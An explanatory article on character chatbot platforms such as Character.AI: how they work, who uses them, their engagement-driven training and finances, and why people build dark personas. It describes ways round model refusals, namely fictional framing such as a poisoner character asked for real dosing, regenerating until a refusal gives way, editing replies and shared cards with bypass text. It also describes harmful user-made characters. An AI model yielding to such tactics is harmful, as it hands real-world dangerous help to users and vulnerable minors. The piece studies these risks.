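# Character chatbots and the risks of long roleplay with dark or villainous personas

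## What character chatbots are

A character chatbot is a computer program that holds a written conversation while playing a character, such as a detective, a dead emperor, an anime heroine or a crime lord. The user writes a line, the program replies in the character's voice, and together they make up a story or just talk. Some of these personas are dark characters, which their writers deliberately made cruel, criminal, abusive or manipulative. Fiction has always included such characters, and most conversations with them are only storytelling.

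Suppose a user is roleplaying with a chatbot that plays a court poisoner called Maren. The user writes that the duke has insulted her in front of the whole hall, and asks what she means to do about it. The chatbot answers as Maren: "He'll drink my health before the week is out, and I'll be the one holding the cup." This reply harms nobody, and a chatbot that refused to answer the question would be useless for fiction. The user's next message keeps the names and setting but asks Maren which substance a person could buy today, how much to use, and how to keep a doctor from noticing. The story is the request's fictional cover. If the chatbot stays in character and answers correctly, it has given a would-be poisoner instructions that work on a real person.

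### The products

A character platform is a service that offers many personas, mostly made by its users, for open-ended conversation. Character.AI is the best known, and JanitorAI, SpicyChat, PolyBuzz, Chub AI and Talkie work the same way. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025) describes the key feature as a public catalogue, where anyone can publish a character for strangers to talk to. It estimates that one platform can hold hundreds of thousands of characters, either invented or taken from films, anime and celebrity life. Character.AI is much bigger, with 18 million chatbots according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026). Kieserman, Mai and colleagues collected the texts behind 5.76 million of them, written by about 338,000 creators.

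A companion app, such as Replika or Nomi, has one lasting persona that acts as the user's friend or partner. Wei and colleagues left Replika out of their study because each user shapes a single private bot over months, and other people can't browse it in a catalogue. Developers train general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer questions and do tasks in one default helpful persona.

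These groups overlap a lot. Anyone can ask an assistant to play a pirate, and many people confide in one. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explains that Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, counted ChatGPT and Claude as "AI companions" in its 2025 survey of teenagers whenever they used them that way. Character.AI has many boyfriend and girlfriend characters, and for someone who talks to the same one every night, it is effectively a companion app. Michael Robb, a researcher at Common Sense Media, lists it as the most popular companion platform among teenagers. Big technology companies are also entering the field, and The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* describes Mark Zuckerberg's growing interest in personalised chatbots for Meta's own apps. This section therefore sorts services by what they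 are set up to offer, though a given user may be doing something else with them.

### What happens inside them

All these products run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes a reply one word or piece of a word at a time, each time calculating which continuations are likely given the text so far. The model receives the story, the character description and the user's latest question as one continuous text. Nothing in this format separates fact from fiction, so if the model treats a question about poison differently from a line about a duke, that is because training made it likely to.

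The text usually begins with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user usually does not see. On a character platform, these instructions include the character definition, which gives the traits, backstory and setting of the character the model is to play, and perhaps some sample dialogue. For the model, Maren consists of that description plus whatever she and the user have written to each other since.

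The context window is the limited amount of text a model can take into account when it writes its next reply. Once a conversation outgrows the window, some of the text is dropped, usually the oldest messages. This matters more for character chats than for most uses of a chatbot, because people save their chats and come back to them. Wei and colleagues found that most platforms offer fairly large windows, and that many sell larger ones by subscription.

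Companies usually make character chatbots by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, rather than building one from scratch. According to Wei and colleagues, character platforms typically fine-tune for a consistent persona and for less restricted dialogue, including sexual dialogue.

Companies that make character chatbots usually start from a model that has already been through safety training. In this training, a developer shows the model good and bad answers to dangerous requests, or scores its attempts, so that it becomes more likely to refuse to give harmful content. Companies can also add separate filters that block certain words or topics. The learned tendency to refuse is stored in the same adjustable numbers that make the model good at dialogue, and later fine-tuning changes those numbers. Wei and colleagues point to research in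 which fine-tuning for one ability damaged a model's behaviour in unrelated areas of safety, so a platform can make its model less cautious without intending to.

Some platforms also let users choose the model behind the characters and adjust its settings, while others hide both. Two people talking to the same villain on the same site may therefore be using models with quite different safety training.

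### How many people use them

Wei and colleagues picked their 16 platforms from the most visited ones on toolify.ai, an index of AI services. The ten busiest are below. The figures are from 2025 or earlier.

| Platform | Monthly visits |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | over 100 million |
| JanitorAI | 102.8 million |
| SpicyChat | 34.4 million |
| PolyBuzz | 19.1 million |
| LoveScape | 17.2 million |
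| CrushOn.AI | 16.2 million |
| Chub AI | 10.6 million |
| Joyland | 6.4 million |
| Talkie | 4.9 million |
| GirlfriendGPT | 4.7 million |

The other six drew between about 0.5 and 1.4 million visits each. All 16 together drew at least 320 million a month, more than three-fifths of them to Character.AI and JanitorAI. JanitorAI gets a small fraction of Character.AI's press coverage despite its large audience. These figures are for visits rather than people, and one devoted user can account for dozens. Website traffic probably also understates the use of services that people mostly reach through a phone app.

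Counts of Character.AI's users vary widely. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, gave figures of 20 million monthly users and an average of 80 minutes a day, which The Decoder compared with 95 minutes for TikTok and 70 for Instagram. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) takes its much larger figure from the company's court papers. The likeliest explanation is that the larger number includes everyone who ever signed up. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) describes American state attorneys general's objections to the sale of the company's data. The attorneys general count more than 21 million accounts in the United States. Over 2.1 million of these, or about one in ten, are registered to minors, not counting children who gave a false age.

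Published figures for American teenagers range from 9% to 77%, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked. The highest and most recent figure comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (October 2026), which reports a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. In that survey, 77% of the teenagers had used AI chatbots or companions in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used one too, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be 13. The 77% figure covers any free-time use of any chatbot, so it mostly measures how many teenagers use products like ChatGPT.

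Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reported the most quoted figure in July 2025: 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion. The researchers had surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 that spring. They defined companions as digital friends or characters that a person can text or talk with at any time, and told respondents not to count homework helpers. But their examples ranged from roleplay with fictional characters to chatting about one's day, so a teenager who had once told ChatGPT about a bad day could reasonably answer yes.

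Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked 1,458 teenagers narrower questions in September and October 2025 and got much lower figures. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) found that 64% used chatbots, with 59% using ChatGPT, 23% Gemini, 9% Character.AI and 3% Claude. Character.AI was twice as common among teenagers in households with incomes under $75,000 (14%) as in richer ones (7%), while ChatGPT was more common in richer households. *How Teens Use and View AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026), based on the same survey, reports that 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation.

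The 9% figure is the best of these for character platforms in the strict sense. It covers only one platform, so the true share at the time was probably somewhat higher. It is also partly out of date, because Character.AI closed open-ended chat to under-18s that November.

The broader surveys are better evidence of how far companion-style use has spread into other products. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 37% of those who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. The best recent source outside the United States is a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. These figures do not separate the use of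 dark characters from the use of kindly ones.

### Character.AI from 2021 to 2024

Character.AI did much to shape the other platforms, and most of the lawsuits and much of the research concern it. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. By March 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had backed it and it was valued at more than a billion dollars, with no revenue, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The founders talked at the time about bringing "personalized superintelligence" to everyone, a very different aim from offering roleplay with characters such as mafia boyfriends.

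On 2 August 2024, Character.AI announced that both founders were returning to Google. *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (Cai, 2024) reported that Google also got a non-exclusive licence to the company's language model technology. Existing investors would sell their shares at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to an unnamed source in The Edge Malaysia (2024); Harrison Dupré puts the deal at $2.7 billion. Some of the research team left with the founders, and the company's top lawyer, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive.

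CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal* quotes the company's plan to use either its own models or other firms', and to focus on post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning. The company had started out building models and would now concentrate on adapting them. It operated for two more years, then filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 to sell itself under court supervision, as the Character.AI Team (2026) announced in *An Update on Character.ai*.

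### Three kinds of risk

People often have different worries about these products, and the poisoner illustrates only one of them, which is that a character may give harmful information that works outside the story. One reply is enough to do the damage, largely regardless of the user's state of mind. An outsider can test for this risk by putting dangerous questions to many characters and judging the answers. Wei and colleagues ran a similar test with questions on topics from fraud to hate speech, and the platforms gave unsafe answers 65.1% of the time, compared with 17.7% for ordinary models.

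Harm to the user from the conversation itself is much harder to test for. A chatbot can deepen someone's isolation or despair without any single reply looking alarming, depending on the user and how long they talk. Even an affectionate character can do this, and it may have a stronger hold on a lonely person than a cruel character would. The best-known allegation, which Harrison Dupré also recounts, involves this kind of harm. In 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and blamed his long and intimate exchanges with the company's chatbots.

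Unsafe answers and harm to the user can each occur without the other. A correct recipe for poison may not upset the person who asked for it, and a conversation that helps to ruin someone may contain no information useful to anybody else. A platform could cut its rate of unsafe answers to almost zero and still have users who can't stop talking to it. Not every nasty reply is a failure, either. Wei and colleagues say they don't want to eliminate unsafe conversation, because a fictional world with only inoffensive people would lack depth.

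The remaining risk is that people publish harmful characters for others to use, and it arises before any conversation starts. On Character.AI, a creator has to supply only a name and a greeting, and the new character is public unless the creator changes the setting. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that the platform checks these texts for slurs and other banned words, but they still found a chatbot whose description called it a "pedophile". They reported it to the company, but it was still there several months later.

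## How a character is built and kept going

The model that plays Maren, the court poisoner, keeps no memory of her between messages. Each time the user sends a message, the platform's software collects her description and the story so far and sends them to the model again. Her behaviour depends on what the software collects and on what the user does with each reply.

### One message from start to finish

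When a user writes, "I follow Maren down to the cellar and ask what's in the green bottle," the software adds this line to the end of a much longer text. That text begins with the platform's own instructions, followed by Maren's character definition, which the software sends to the model again with every message. Wei and colleagues found that most character pages show only a short introduction and some tags. The user therefore usually can't read the full definition or see what Maren's creator told the model to do.

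The next part is the user's persona, a short description of the character they are playing. In this story the user plays Aldric, the duke's 35-year-old steward, though the person typing may be 14. Unless the platform adds real account information to the text, Aldric's age is the only one the model receives.

The software then adds any stored memories or summaries, followed by the most recent messages. This arrangement is common, though the details differ between services. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI characters that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The input to the model behind them is the system prompt, the character's instructions and the conversation history, joined end to end.

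The model predicts a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and repeats this until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities: the software raises each one to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to 100%. For example, the next word after "The bottle contains" might be "wine" with a probability of 70%, "medicine" with 20% and "nothing" with 10%. At a temperature of 2 these become 52%, 28% and 20%, and at 0.5 they become 91%, 7% and 2%. A high temperature makes a character more surprising, but it also makes unlikely replies more common, including some that safety training had made unlikely.

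Before the user sees the reply, the platform may run it through an output filter, which can be a list of banned words or a second model that classifies text as acceptable or unacceptable. The filter can block the reply or have the model generate a new one. Platforms can check the user's message in the same way before it reaches the model.

The displayed reply may still have little to do with what the user asked. Wei and colleagues found that some characters gave the same first reply to any message, and that some platforms' length limits cut answers off halfway. They had to ask each test question twice to get around both problems.

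The user can now answer Maren, rate her reply, ask for another version or, on many services, rewrite it. The software adds the version the user keeps to the conversation history and sends it back to the model with the next message.

### What fits in the context window

Suppose Maren runs on a model with a context window of 8,000 tokens. Her definition, including the platform's instructions and Aldric's persona, takes 1,000 tokens, and stored memory takes 500, which leaves 6,500 for messages. If each message is 150 tokens, or roughly 110 English words, 43 messages fit, including the reply the model is about to write.

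| Part of the window | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Definition | 1,000 |
| Memory | 500 |
| 42 earlier messages | 6,300 |
| The next reply | 150 |
| Unused | 50 |
| Total | 8,000 |

A keen user can exchange 42 messages, 21 from each side, in an evening. At 180 messages, the story contains 27,000 tokens, but the model receives only the last 42 messages. The user can still scroll up and read the other 138, so they can be baffled when Maren has no idea what happened at the banquet.

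Losing some messages changes who the character is. For example, Maren might kill a child by mistake, swear in message 20 never to poison anyone again, and try to live honestly afterwards. From message 63 onwards the oath is outside the window, but the full definition, which calls her a ruthless poisoner, remains. Unless memory or a recent message mentions the oath, the model receives a description of a killer and little to contradict it. Losing old messages therefore tends to pull a character back towards its written definition, which for a dark character means towards cruelty. Long conversations can also pull a character away from its definition, which is one form of persona drift.

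Facts about the real person disappear in the same way. If the user stepped out of the story in message 30 to say that she was 15 and having a terrible week, the model no longer receives that message from message 73 on. If the character's later replies are meant to reflect such a remark, the platform has to store it somewhere else.

The 500 tokens of memory are there to limit these losses. Platforms can let users save facts by hand, or have a model summarise messages as they drop out. But fitting 138 messages, or 20,700 tokens, into 500 tokens leaves fewer than four tokens per message. A summary would probably include "Maren gave up poison after the child died", which is short and obviously important, but leave out her hesitation before she said it and whatever Aldric said to comfort her.

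A wrong summary can do more damage than a missing one. If it falsely records that Aldric helped to kill the child, the model has no original text to check against and will continue the story as though he did. When the software later summarises the summary, the mistake may become permanent.

A bigger window, which many platforms sell by subscription, delays the problem. With 32,000 tokens and everything else unchanged, 202 earlier messages would fit, enough for the whole 180-message story. A longer definition brings the problem on sooner. If the creator doubled Maren's definition to 2,000 tokens, only 35 earlier messages would fit in the 8,000-token window.

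Creators of elaborate worlds get around this with a lorebook, a collection of background facts that the software inserts only when a keyword appears in the recent conversation. Forty entries of 100 tokens each would fill half of Maren's window if they were always included. With a lorebook, the entry on the Saltmarsh guild is added only when someone mentions Saltmarsh, and three active entries take up 300 tokens, the space of two messages. According to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*, Character.AI introduced its own Lorebook in beta in 2026 to let creators attach histories, places and backstories that carry across chats. An entry can also affect a character's behaviour, for example by stating that Maren hates the duke's daughter, and a moderator who checked only her main definition would miss it.

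### Edits and second versions

Because sampling is random, the same text can produce a different reply each time. Most people who ask for another version presumably just want better writing, but a user can also keep asking until an unlikely reply appears. Suppose the model refuses a request 90% of the time at a given point in the story. Each new version is an independent draw with the same odds, so the chance of getting at least one answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or nearly two in three, after ten tries and 90% after twenty-two. A safety test that asked for only one version of each reply would make this character look much safer than it is for a user who keeps trying.

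The choice also affects later replies. If the user keeps the one version in which Maren answered and discards nine refusals, the conversation history no longer contains a refusal. The model then continues a story in which Maren answers questions of this kind, so a similar answer becomes more likely. A series of small choices, each only slightly darker than the last, can lead the model to write things it would have been very unlikely to write in one step.

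Editing is quicker, since the user can type the line they wanted Maren to say. Unless the platform marks the change, the model receives the edited line as Maren's own words and continues from there. Most of this is ordinary authorship. Users can also cut lines they find too vicious, and Maren's later replies will probably be gentler. But retries and edits make transcripts harder to interpret. A screenshot of a character saying something appalling doesn't show whether the model wrote it on the first attempt or the thirtieth, or whether the user wrote it. Only the platform's records could settle that, if it kept the discarded versions.

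### Commercial services and the open alternative

On a service like Character.AI, one company stores the character definitions, runs the model, applies the filters and keeps the records. Hobbyists can build much the same thing from separate parts. *Character Flaws*, a study by the online network analysis company Graphika, describes how. Graphika's researchers looked for harmful characters on five sites in early 2025 and collected the 20,000 most popular recent posts from each of eight Reddit forums.

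The central part is a front end such as SillyTavern, a program that provides the chat window and assembles the text for the model but contains no model of its own. The user can connect it to a downloadable model running on their own computer, such as Meta's Llama or Mistral's Mixtral, or to a commercial model such as ChatGPT or Claude. Commercial models are reached through an API, a connection that lets other programs send text to a company's model for a fee. Users can move characters between these systems as character cards, files that contain the character's definition and that people share on sites such as Chub AI.

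Anyone with the skill can fine-tune a downloadable model for roleplay, and its developer can't control the result. This training can weaken the model's refusals, sometimes on purpose. Most users don't need to do it themselves. Graphika found experts who tuned and ran their own models, but also beginners who relied on ready-made settings and strangers' advice. Because its researchers searched for harmful characters, their work shows what these tools make possible but provides little evidence of what the average SillyTavern user does with them.

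Other platforms fall between the two, hosting the characters but letting users choose the model. The arrangements differ most in who can stop a reply.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who can apply a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Closed platform | The platform | The platform, at every step |
| Platform where the user picks the model | The platform or an outside supplier | The platform, and the supplier if the model is on its servers |
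| Front end with a commercial model | The model's developer | The developer, who can also close the account |
| Front end with a downloaded model | The user | Only the user |

In the last arrangement, the original developer's safety training is the only protection the user didn't choose, and further training can remove it. A card site can delete a harmful character, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

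Developers have more control when a character runs on their own servers, though they may know little about where the text comes from. Graphika found cards advertised as working well with particular commercial models, and cards with text added to get around those models' refusals. People also traded API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer, so a developer who closes an account over how it was used may be punishing the wrong person.

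When Character.AI stopped building its own models, it switched to open-weight ones, which anyone can download. A commercial app on a teenager's phone and a hobbyist's computer could therefore be using versions of the same model, with quite different filters.

### Training for engagement

Companies that run character services need a way to decide which model is best, but there is no standard test of how enjoyable a model is to talk to. Many instead measure engagement, meaning how much people talk to the characters and whether they come back. Chai Research, which runs the roleplay and companion app Chai, published an unusually frank account of its method in 2023.

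Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a fairly small open model, on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary conversation had made its replies bland. Then they trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict whether a reply would keep the user engaged. The training examples needed no hand labeling. In the simplest version, a reply counted as a success if the user wrote anything after it, so only the last reply in each conversation counted as a failure. Another version counted a reply as a failure if the user asked for a new one, and a third used the star ratings that the app requested for 5% of replies.

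When a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted several replies, four in some of the tests, and the app displayed the one that a reward model predicted would be most engaging. In live tests against the same chatbot without a reward model, conversations were up to 70% longer, and the number of new users who stayed with the app rose by more than 30%. The reward model worked much better with more training data. One trained on 24 million examples lengthened conversations by about 50%, although part of that gain came from letting it process more of the preceding dialogue.

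Replies need to become only slightly more engaging to produce a 70% increase in conversation length, because small changes add up over a conversation. If a user has a 90% chance of answering each reply, the average conversation contains ten user messages. If the chance rises to 94%, the average is nearly 17.

People stop talking for good reasons as well as bad ones. If Maren told a tired user to go to bed, and the user did, Irvine and colleagues' simplest measure would count her reply as a failure. Longer conversations may well mean that users are enjoying themselves more, but the measure would give the same score to a user who wanted to stop and couldn't.

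*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), another paper from Chai, defined engagement as the average time spent per visiting user, which has the same weakness. The *Applied Research* page on Chai Research's website gives engagement and monetisation as examples of measures that rise when its AI improves. Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter for AI engineers, reported that Chai had cut its live comparisons of models from three or four weeks to three or four hours and was deploying more than 100 models a week. Tests that last a few hours can show which model keeps people typing, but they are much too short to detect whether someone is becoming dependent on a character.

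Meta's method depends more on human judgement. Nie and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 and produced 15 versions of their model between January 2024 and September 2025. Paid annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and the researchers used these choices to train a reward model that gives each reply a score, r. The predicted chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a reply that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88%. The researchers then trained the chat model to produce higher-scoring replies.

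The researchers also tried to predict users' behaviour directly, including emoji reactions, written feedback and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. These signals were noisy, and they ended up using only two, continuing and giving a thumbs up, and only to help select training examples. Engagement was still the goal. After the public launch in July 2024, the researchers compared new versions with the existing one in seven-day trials, and seven out of eight raised engagement. The best results were an 8.8% gain in breadth and a 19.4% gain in depth, two measures based on the behaviour of large groups of users.

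Both methods discourage refusals to some degree. A refusal in the middle of a story is usually annoying, so users are likely to regenerate it or leave, and either reaction would count against it in Chai's labels. Meta's annotators had to say whether each reply was a "false refusal", meaning the model had declined something it should have gone along with. Reducing those mistakes is reasonable, and Nie and colleagues also filtered their data for safety before training. But a model still has to learn to tell false refusals from proper ones, which is difficult in cases like a villain asking about poison.

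Meta also trained its characters to stick to their definitions. Annotators mildly challenged each character and marked replies that broke its instructions. Such violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8% during the project. This training improves a friendly character, but it should also make a character defined as cruel more consistently cruel.

Irvine and colleagues trained their reward model on conversations from across the app, so whatever kept people talking to the most popular characters could also influence how every character spoke. Meta's researchers limited any one character to 3% of their training conversations, partly to keep the favourites from dominating.

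### Running costs and revenue

Private companies rarely publish what their chatbots cost to run, but Character.AI had to tell a court. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave the figures in a sworn declaration in October 2026. Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026) describes the declaration in detail. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) adds numbers that the technology news site 404 Media took from the same document.

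The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025, and about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026 ($56.1 million in total). Subscriptions brought in roughly $0.6 million in January 2024 and $2.8 million in August 2026. Advertising, which the company introduced in mid-2025, grew from $0.5 million that July to $2.5 million in August 2026. Total revenue that month was $5.3 million, its highest ever, but the company was still losing $8–9 million a month.

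According to the declaration, the company had about 12 million monthly users. It was therefore earning around 44 cents per user in August, while computing alone cost about 58 cents per user at the year's average rate. Active users spent an average of 120 minutes a day on the service, also according to the declaration. The previous chief executive had given figures of 20 million users and 80 minutes. If both sets of numbers are right, the audience had shrunk by 40% while the total time people spent on the service had hardly changed. Rijo points out that it is unclear from the filing whether the company measured this before or after it closed open-ended chat to minors.

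People disagree about why Character.AI failed. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes the chief executive, who blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, argues that the company would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. For Character.AI, the figures support Koebler's argument. Computing and staff together cost about $9.5 million a month in 2026, so the company would have lost money even without legal bills. The lawsuits still mattered because the company depended on investors to cover its losses, and Rijo reports that legal and regulatory trouble drove them away.

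Koebler's title overstates the case for the industry as a whole, though. Latent Space put Chai's revenue at over $22 million when the company had 11 employees and 1.4 million daily users. Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, an investor research report, later estimated about $40 million a year and attributed part of Chai's lower costs to its smaller models. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier. Demand is growing, and a company with cheaper models and fewer staff may be able to profit from it.

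The figures imply a strong incentive to make each message cheaper. ZenML's *Scaling a High-Traffic LLM Chat Application to 30,000 Messages Per Second* describes how Character.AI already relied on custom models and caching in 2023. Caching stores the calculations for text the model has already processed, so that it doesn't have to redo them for every new message. Without caching, the model would process about 7,800 tokens in Maren's full window to write a 150-token reply. Adams wrote that the company later saved money by moving to cheaper processors and adapting open models. Sacra reports that an improvement in January 2026 halved the cost per token.

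Sacra also reports over a billion queries a day. At the 2026 rate of spending, a thousand queries would cost about 23 cents. Someone who sent 200 messages a day would therefore cost around $1.40 a month, three times what the average user brought in. The company loses money on an enthusiast who pays nothing, unless advertising covers the cost. It gains most from users who are attached enough to subscribe, or who see enough advertisements to pay for their own messages.

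This gives platforms a reason to encourage attachment and to charge for features that attached users want, such as a character that remembers them. It may also discourage spending on safety, since checking every reply with a second model makes each message cost more. The bankruptcy figures don't show whether Character.AI ever skimped on its filters for that reason.

Saved conversations are valuable both as training data and for sale. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that bidding for the account information and chat logs of about 21 million Character.AI users was to start at $10 million, or roughly 48 cents per user.

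## Why people make and talk to dark characters

Many of the most popular dark characters on Character.AI are love interests. The character is often a mafia boss, school bully or jealous husband who wants the person the user plays, and his cruelty creates the story's conflict. Fewer people make characters that encourage eating disorders, glorify real killers or sexualize children, and they usually do so for other reasons.

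### The most popular characters

Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, studied 2.1 million English greetings, the opening messages with which characters start a chat. The character with the most chats in their data was Scaramouche, a villain from the video game *Genshin Impact*, with 457 million. Sukuna, a murderous villain from an anime series, came second with 333 million, and Alice the Bully was fourth with 259 million. The rest of the top ten included a billionaire, a psychologist and several heroes, so villains were popular but did not dominate the site.

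Most creators wrote very little. Lee and Joseph found that only 33% of characters had a long description and only 4% had anything in the "definition" field, which has room for 32,000 letters. If a creator writes only "cold mafia husband", the model has to supply the rest, presumably from the romances and crime stories in its training data, so the creator may not know how cruel the character will be.

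Kieserman and colleagues looked at fewer characters in more detail. From the 5.76 million they had collected between April and August 2025, they took the 1,000 with the most messages and the 1,000 with the most upvotes, or 1,468 after removing duplicates. They compared these with 1,000 characters chosen at random. The median popular character had exchanged 28.8 million messages with users, while the median random one had exchanged 796. Researchers read the texts and coded the relationship each one set up with the user. The coders agreed closely (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect).

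| What the character's text contains | Popular | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Obsessive or controlling attachment | 18% | 9% |
| School setting | 20% | 14% |
| Danger, captivity or similar | 10% | 10% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |
| Character from existing fiction | 39% | 57% |

Violence was nearly twice as common among popular characters as among random ones, so users seem to seek it out, though the site's recommendations may also have contributed. The 22% covers characters as different as a husband who slaps the user, a devoted boyfriend who would kill for them, and an enemy soldier. Characters were violent towards the user more often than the user was towards them, and the stories often treated violence as an obstacle to love rather than a reason to leave. In one, a character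 hates and abuses the user, who has to make him fall in love with them.

The school settings suggest a young audience, but the paper's data don't support its claim that an "overwhelming majority" of characters are underage. Only 344 of the popular characters had a stated age, and 21% of those included someone aged 13 to 17, or about 5% of all the popular characters. The true share is probably higher, since a creator can put a character in a classroom without giving an age.

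All these figures describe what creators wrote. Kieserman and colleagues did not see the conversations, but they did check that the text reaches the model. They made 40 copies of one character, each with its age in a single field, and asked each copy how old it was. Thirty-nine answered correctly and one refused. The researchers leave open the harder question of whether a violent description reliably produces a violent chatbot.

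### What users want, and what they complain about

To find out why people like these stories, Kieserman and colleagues also read 2,078 posts from seven Reddit forums. Some users wanted to feel loved or looked after, which they had never experienced with a real partner. Others turned to characters when friends and family weren't around, or wanted to try out sexual interests such as bondage and domination. Writers used characters to get past writer's block and enjoyed not knowing what would come next. One user acted out situations that had previously triggered mental health episodes, because nobody could get hurt, and considered this an important part of recovery.

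These motives don't explain why someone would choose a bully over a kind character, but research on films offers a few clues. In *The attraction of evil*, Schramm and Sartorius (2024) asked 47 women about their favourite "bad boy" from a film or series. They linked romantic attachment to him with a playful, uncommitted approach to love and a taste for intense experiences, though the sample is too small to settle much. *We Don't Choose Whom We Love*, a study of attraction to villains, cites the idea that fiction makes such a preference less threatening to a person's self-image, so people may be more honest about fictional villains than real ones.

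Far more of the Reddit users complained that characters weren't sexual enough than that they were too sexual. Character.AI's filters sometimes stopped a reply halfway through or interrupted a scene at its climax, and many users believed the filters had made characters duller. A minority had characters turn romantic without encouragement, even in stories about parents and children. One user posted a screenshot of a character's coercive sexual behaviour, with a warning for others who also found descriptions of sexual assault distressing.

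Some users couldn't stop chatting. Several shared screenshots showing around 19 hours of use in a day, one person had skipped classes, and another averaged almost seven hours a day and felt lonelier for it. A few were grateful that the chats had drawn them away from addictions they considered worse. The researchers deliberately gathered 830 posts about self-described addiction, so the posts can't show how common the problem is.

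When a character gave a nasty reply, some users blamed the company, some blamed the character's creator, and others asked what the person chatting had done to provoke it. Some creators put disclaimers in their characters' greetings because they couldn't fully control what the characters would say.

### Characters made to cause harm

Graphika's researchers searched Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for three categories of harmful character that were active on 31 January 2025. They were not looking for the most popular characters.

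Sexualised minors were by far the largest category, with more than 10,000 characters. Most were on Chub AI, where 7,140 were labelled as sexualised girls and about 4,000 as underage characters in abusive scenarios. Graphika reports finding "over 100" on the other four platforms. Part of this gap may be because openly labelled characters are much easier to find.

The second category was characters that encourage eating disorders or self-harm. Graphika gives no total for these, but says some act as friends who share the user's behaviour and others as harsh coaches who insult the user to keep them going. Hateful and violent extremist characters were rare, with no more than 50 on any platform. They included historical dictators, real mass killers and racist caricatures.

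Creators wrote some of these characters, including the racist caricatures and many of the sexualised minors, as victims, which leaves the role of abuser to the user. A platform that checked only for cruel characters would miss them.

The people who make dark characters come from different communities. Eating disorder and self-harm communities existed long before these chatbots, mainly on X and Tumblr, and their members often say they joined to feel less alone. A character offers them company at any hour. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, warns in CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* that supportive characters can amplify a person's most destructive urges. True-crime fans, another established group, make characters of real killers, mostly for romantic or sexual roleplay.

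Makers of extreme sexual characters formed communities around the technology on Reddit, 4chan and Discord. Those on Reddit broadly agreed that under-18s shouldn't use adult platforms, but disagreed about sexualised characters who were minors. Contributors on 4chan showed little concern. Extremist characters with no sexual purpose seemed to come from individuals rather than communities.

Graphika's keyword searches miss characters whose creators avoid the obvious words, and its counts don't show how many people use the characters. The researchers didn't talk to any of the chatbots presented as sexualised minors, so that figure rests on labels and descriptions. The extremist category may have been larger than it looked, or it may have grown. In March 2026 Futurism found a single Character.AI account with 24 characters modelled on real killers, nearly half of Graphika's maximum for an entire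 platform. Most read like fan fiction, and one description called a school shooter "caring, sweet and violent". Futurism had first told the company about such characters in 2024, and the company had deleted the examples it received.

### The comparison with fiction

Defenders of dark roleplay can point out that audiences have long sought out stories about monsters. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, a review of research on horror films, traces horror in literature back to *Gilgamesh* and *Beowulf*. Kieserman and colleagues compare the kidnappers and abusers on Character.AI with those in fan fiction and romance novels, where a woman may fall in love with her captor. Villains also need some freedom to be convincing, because a story about an abusive man with no charm would be a poor guide to real abusive men.

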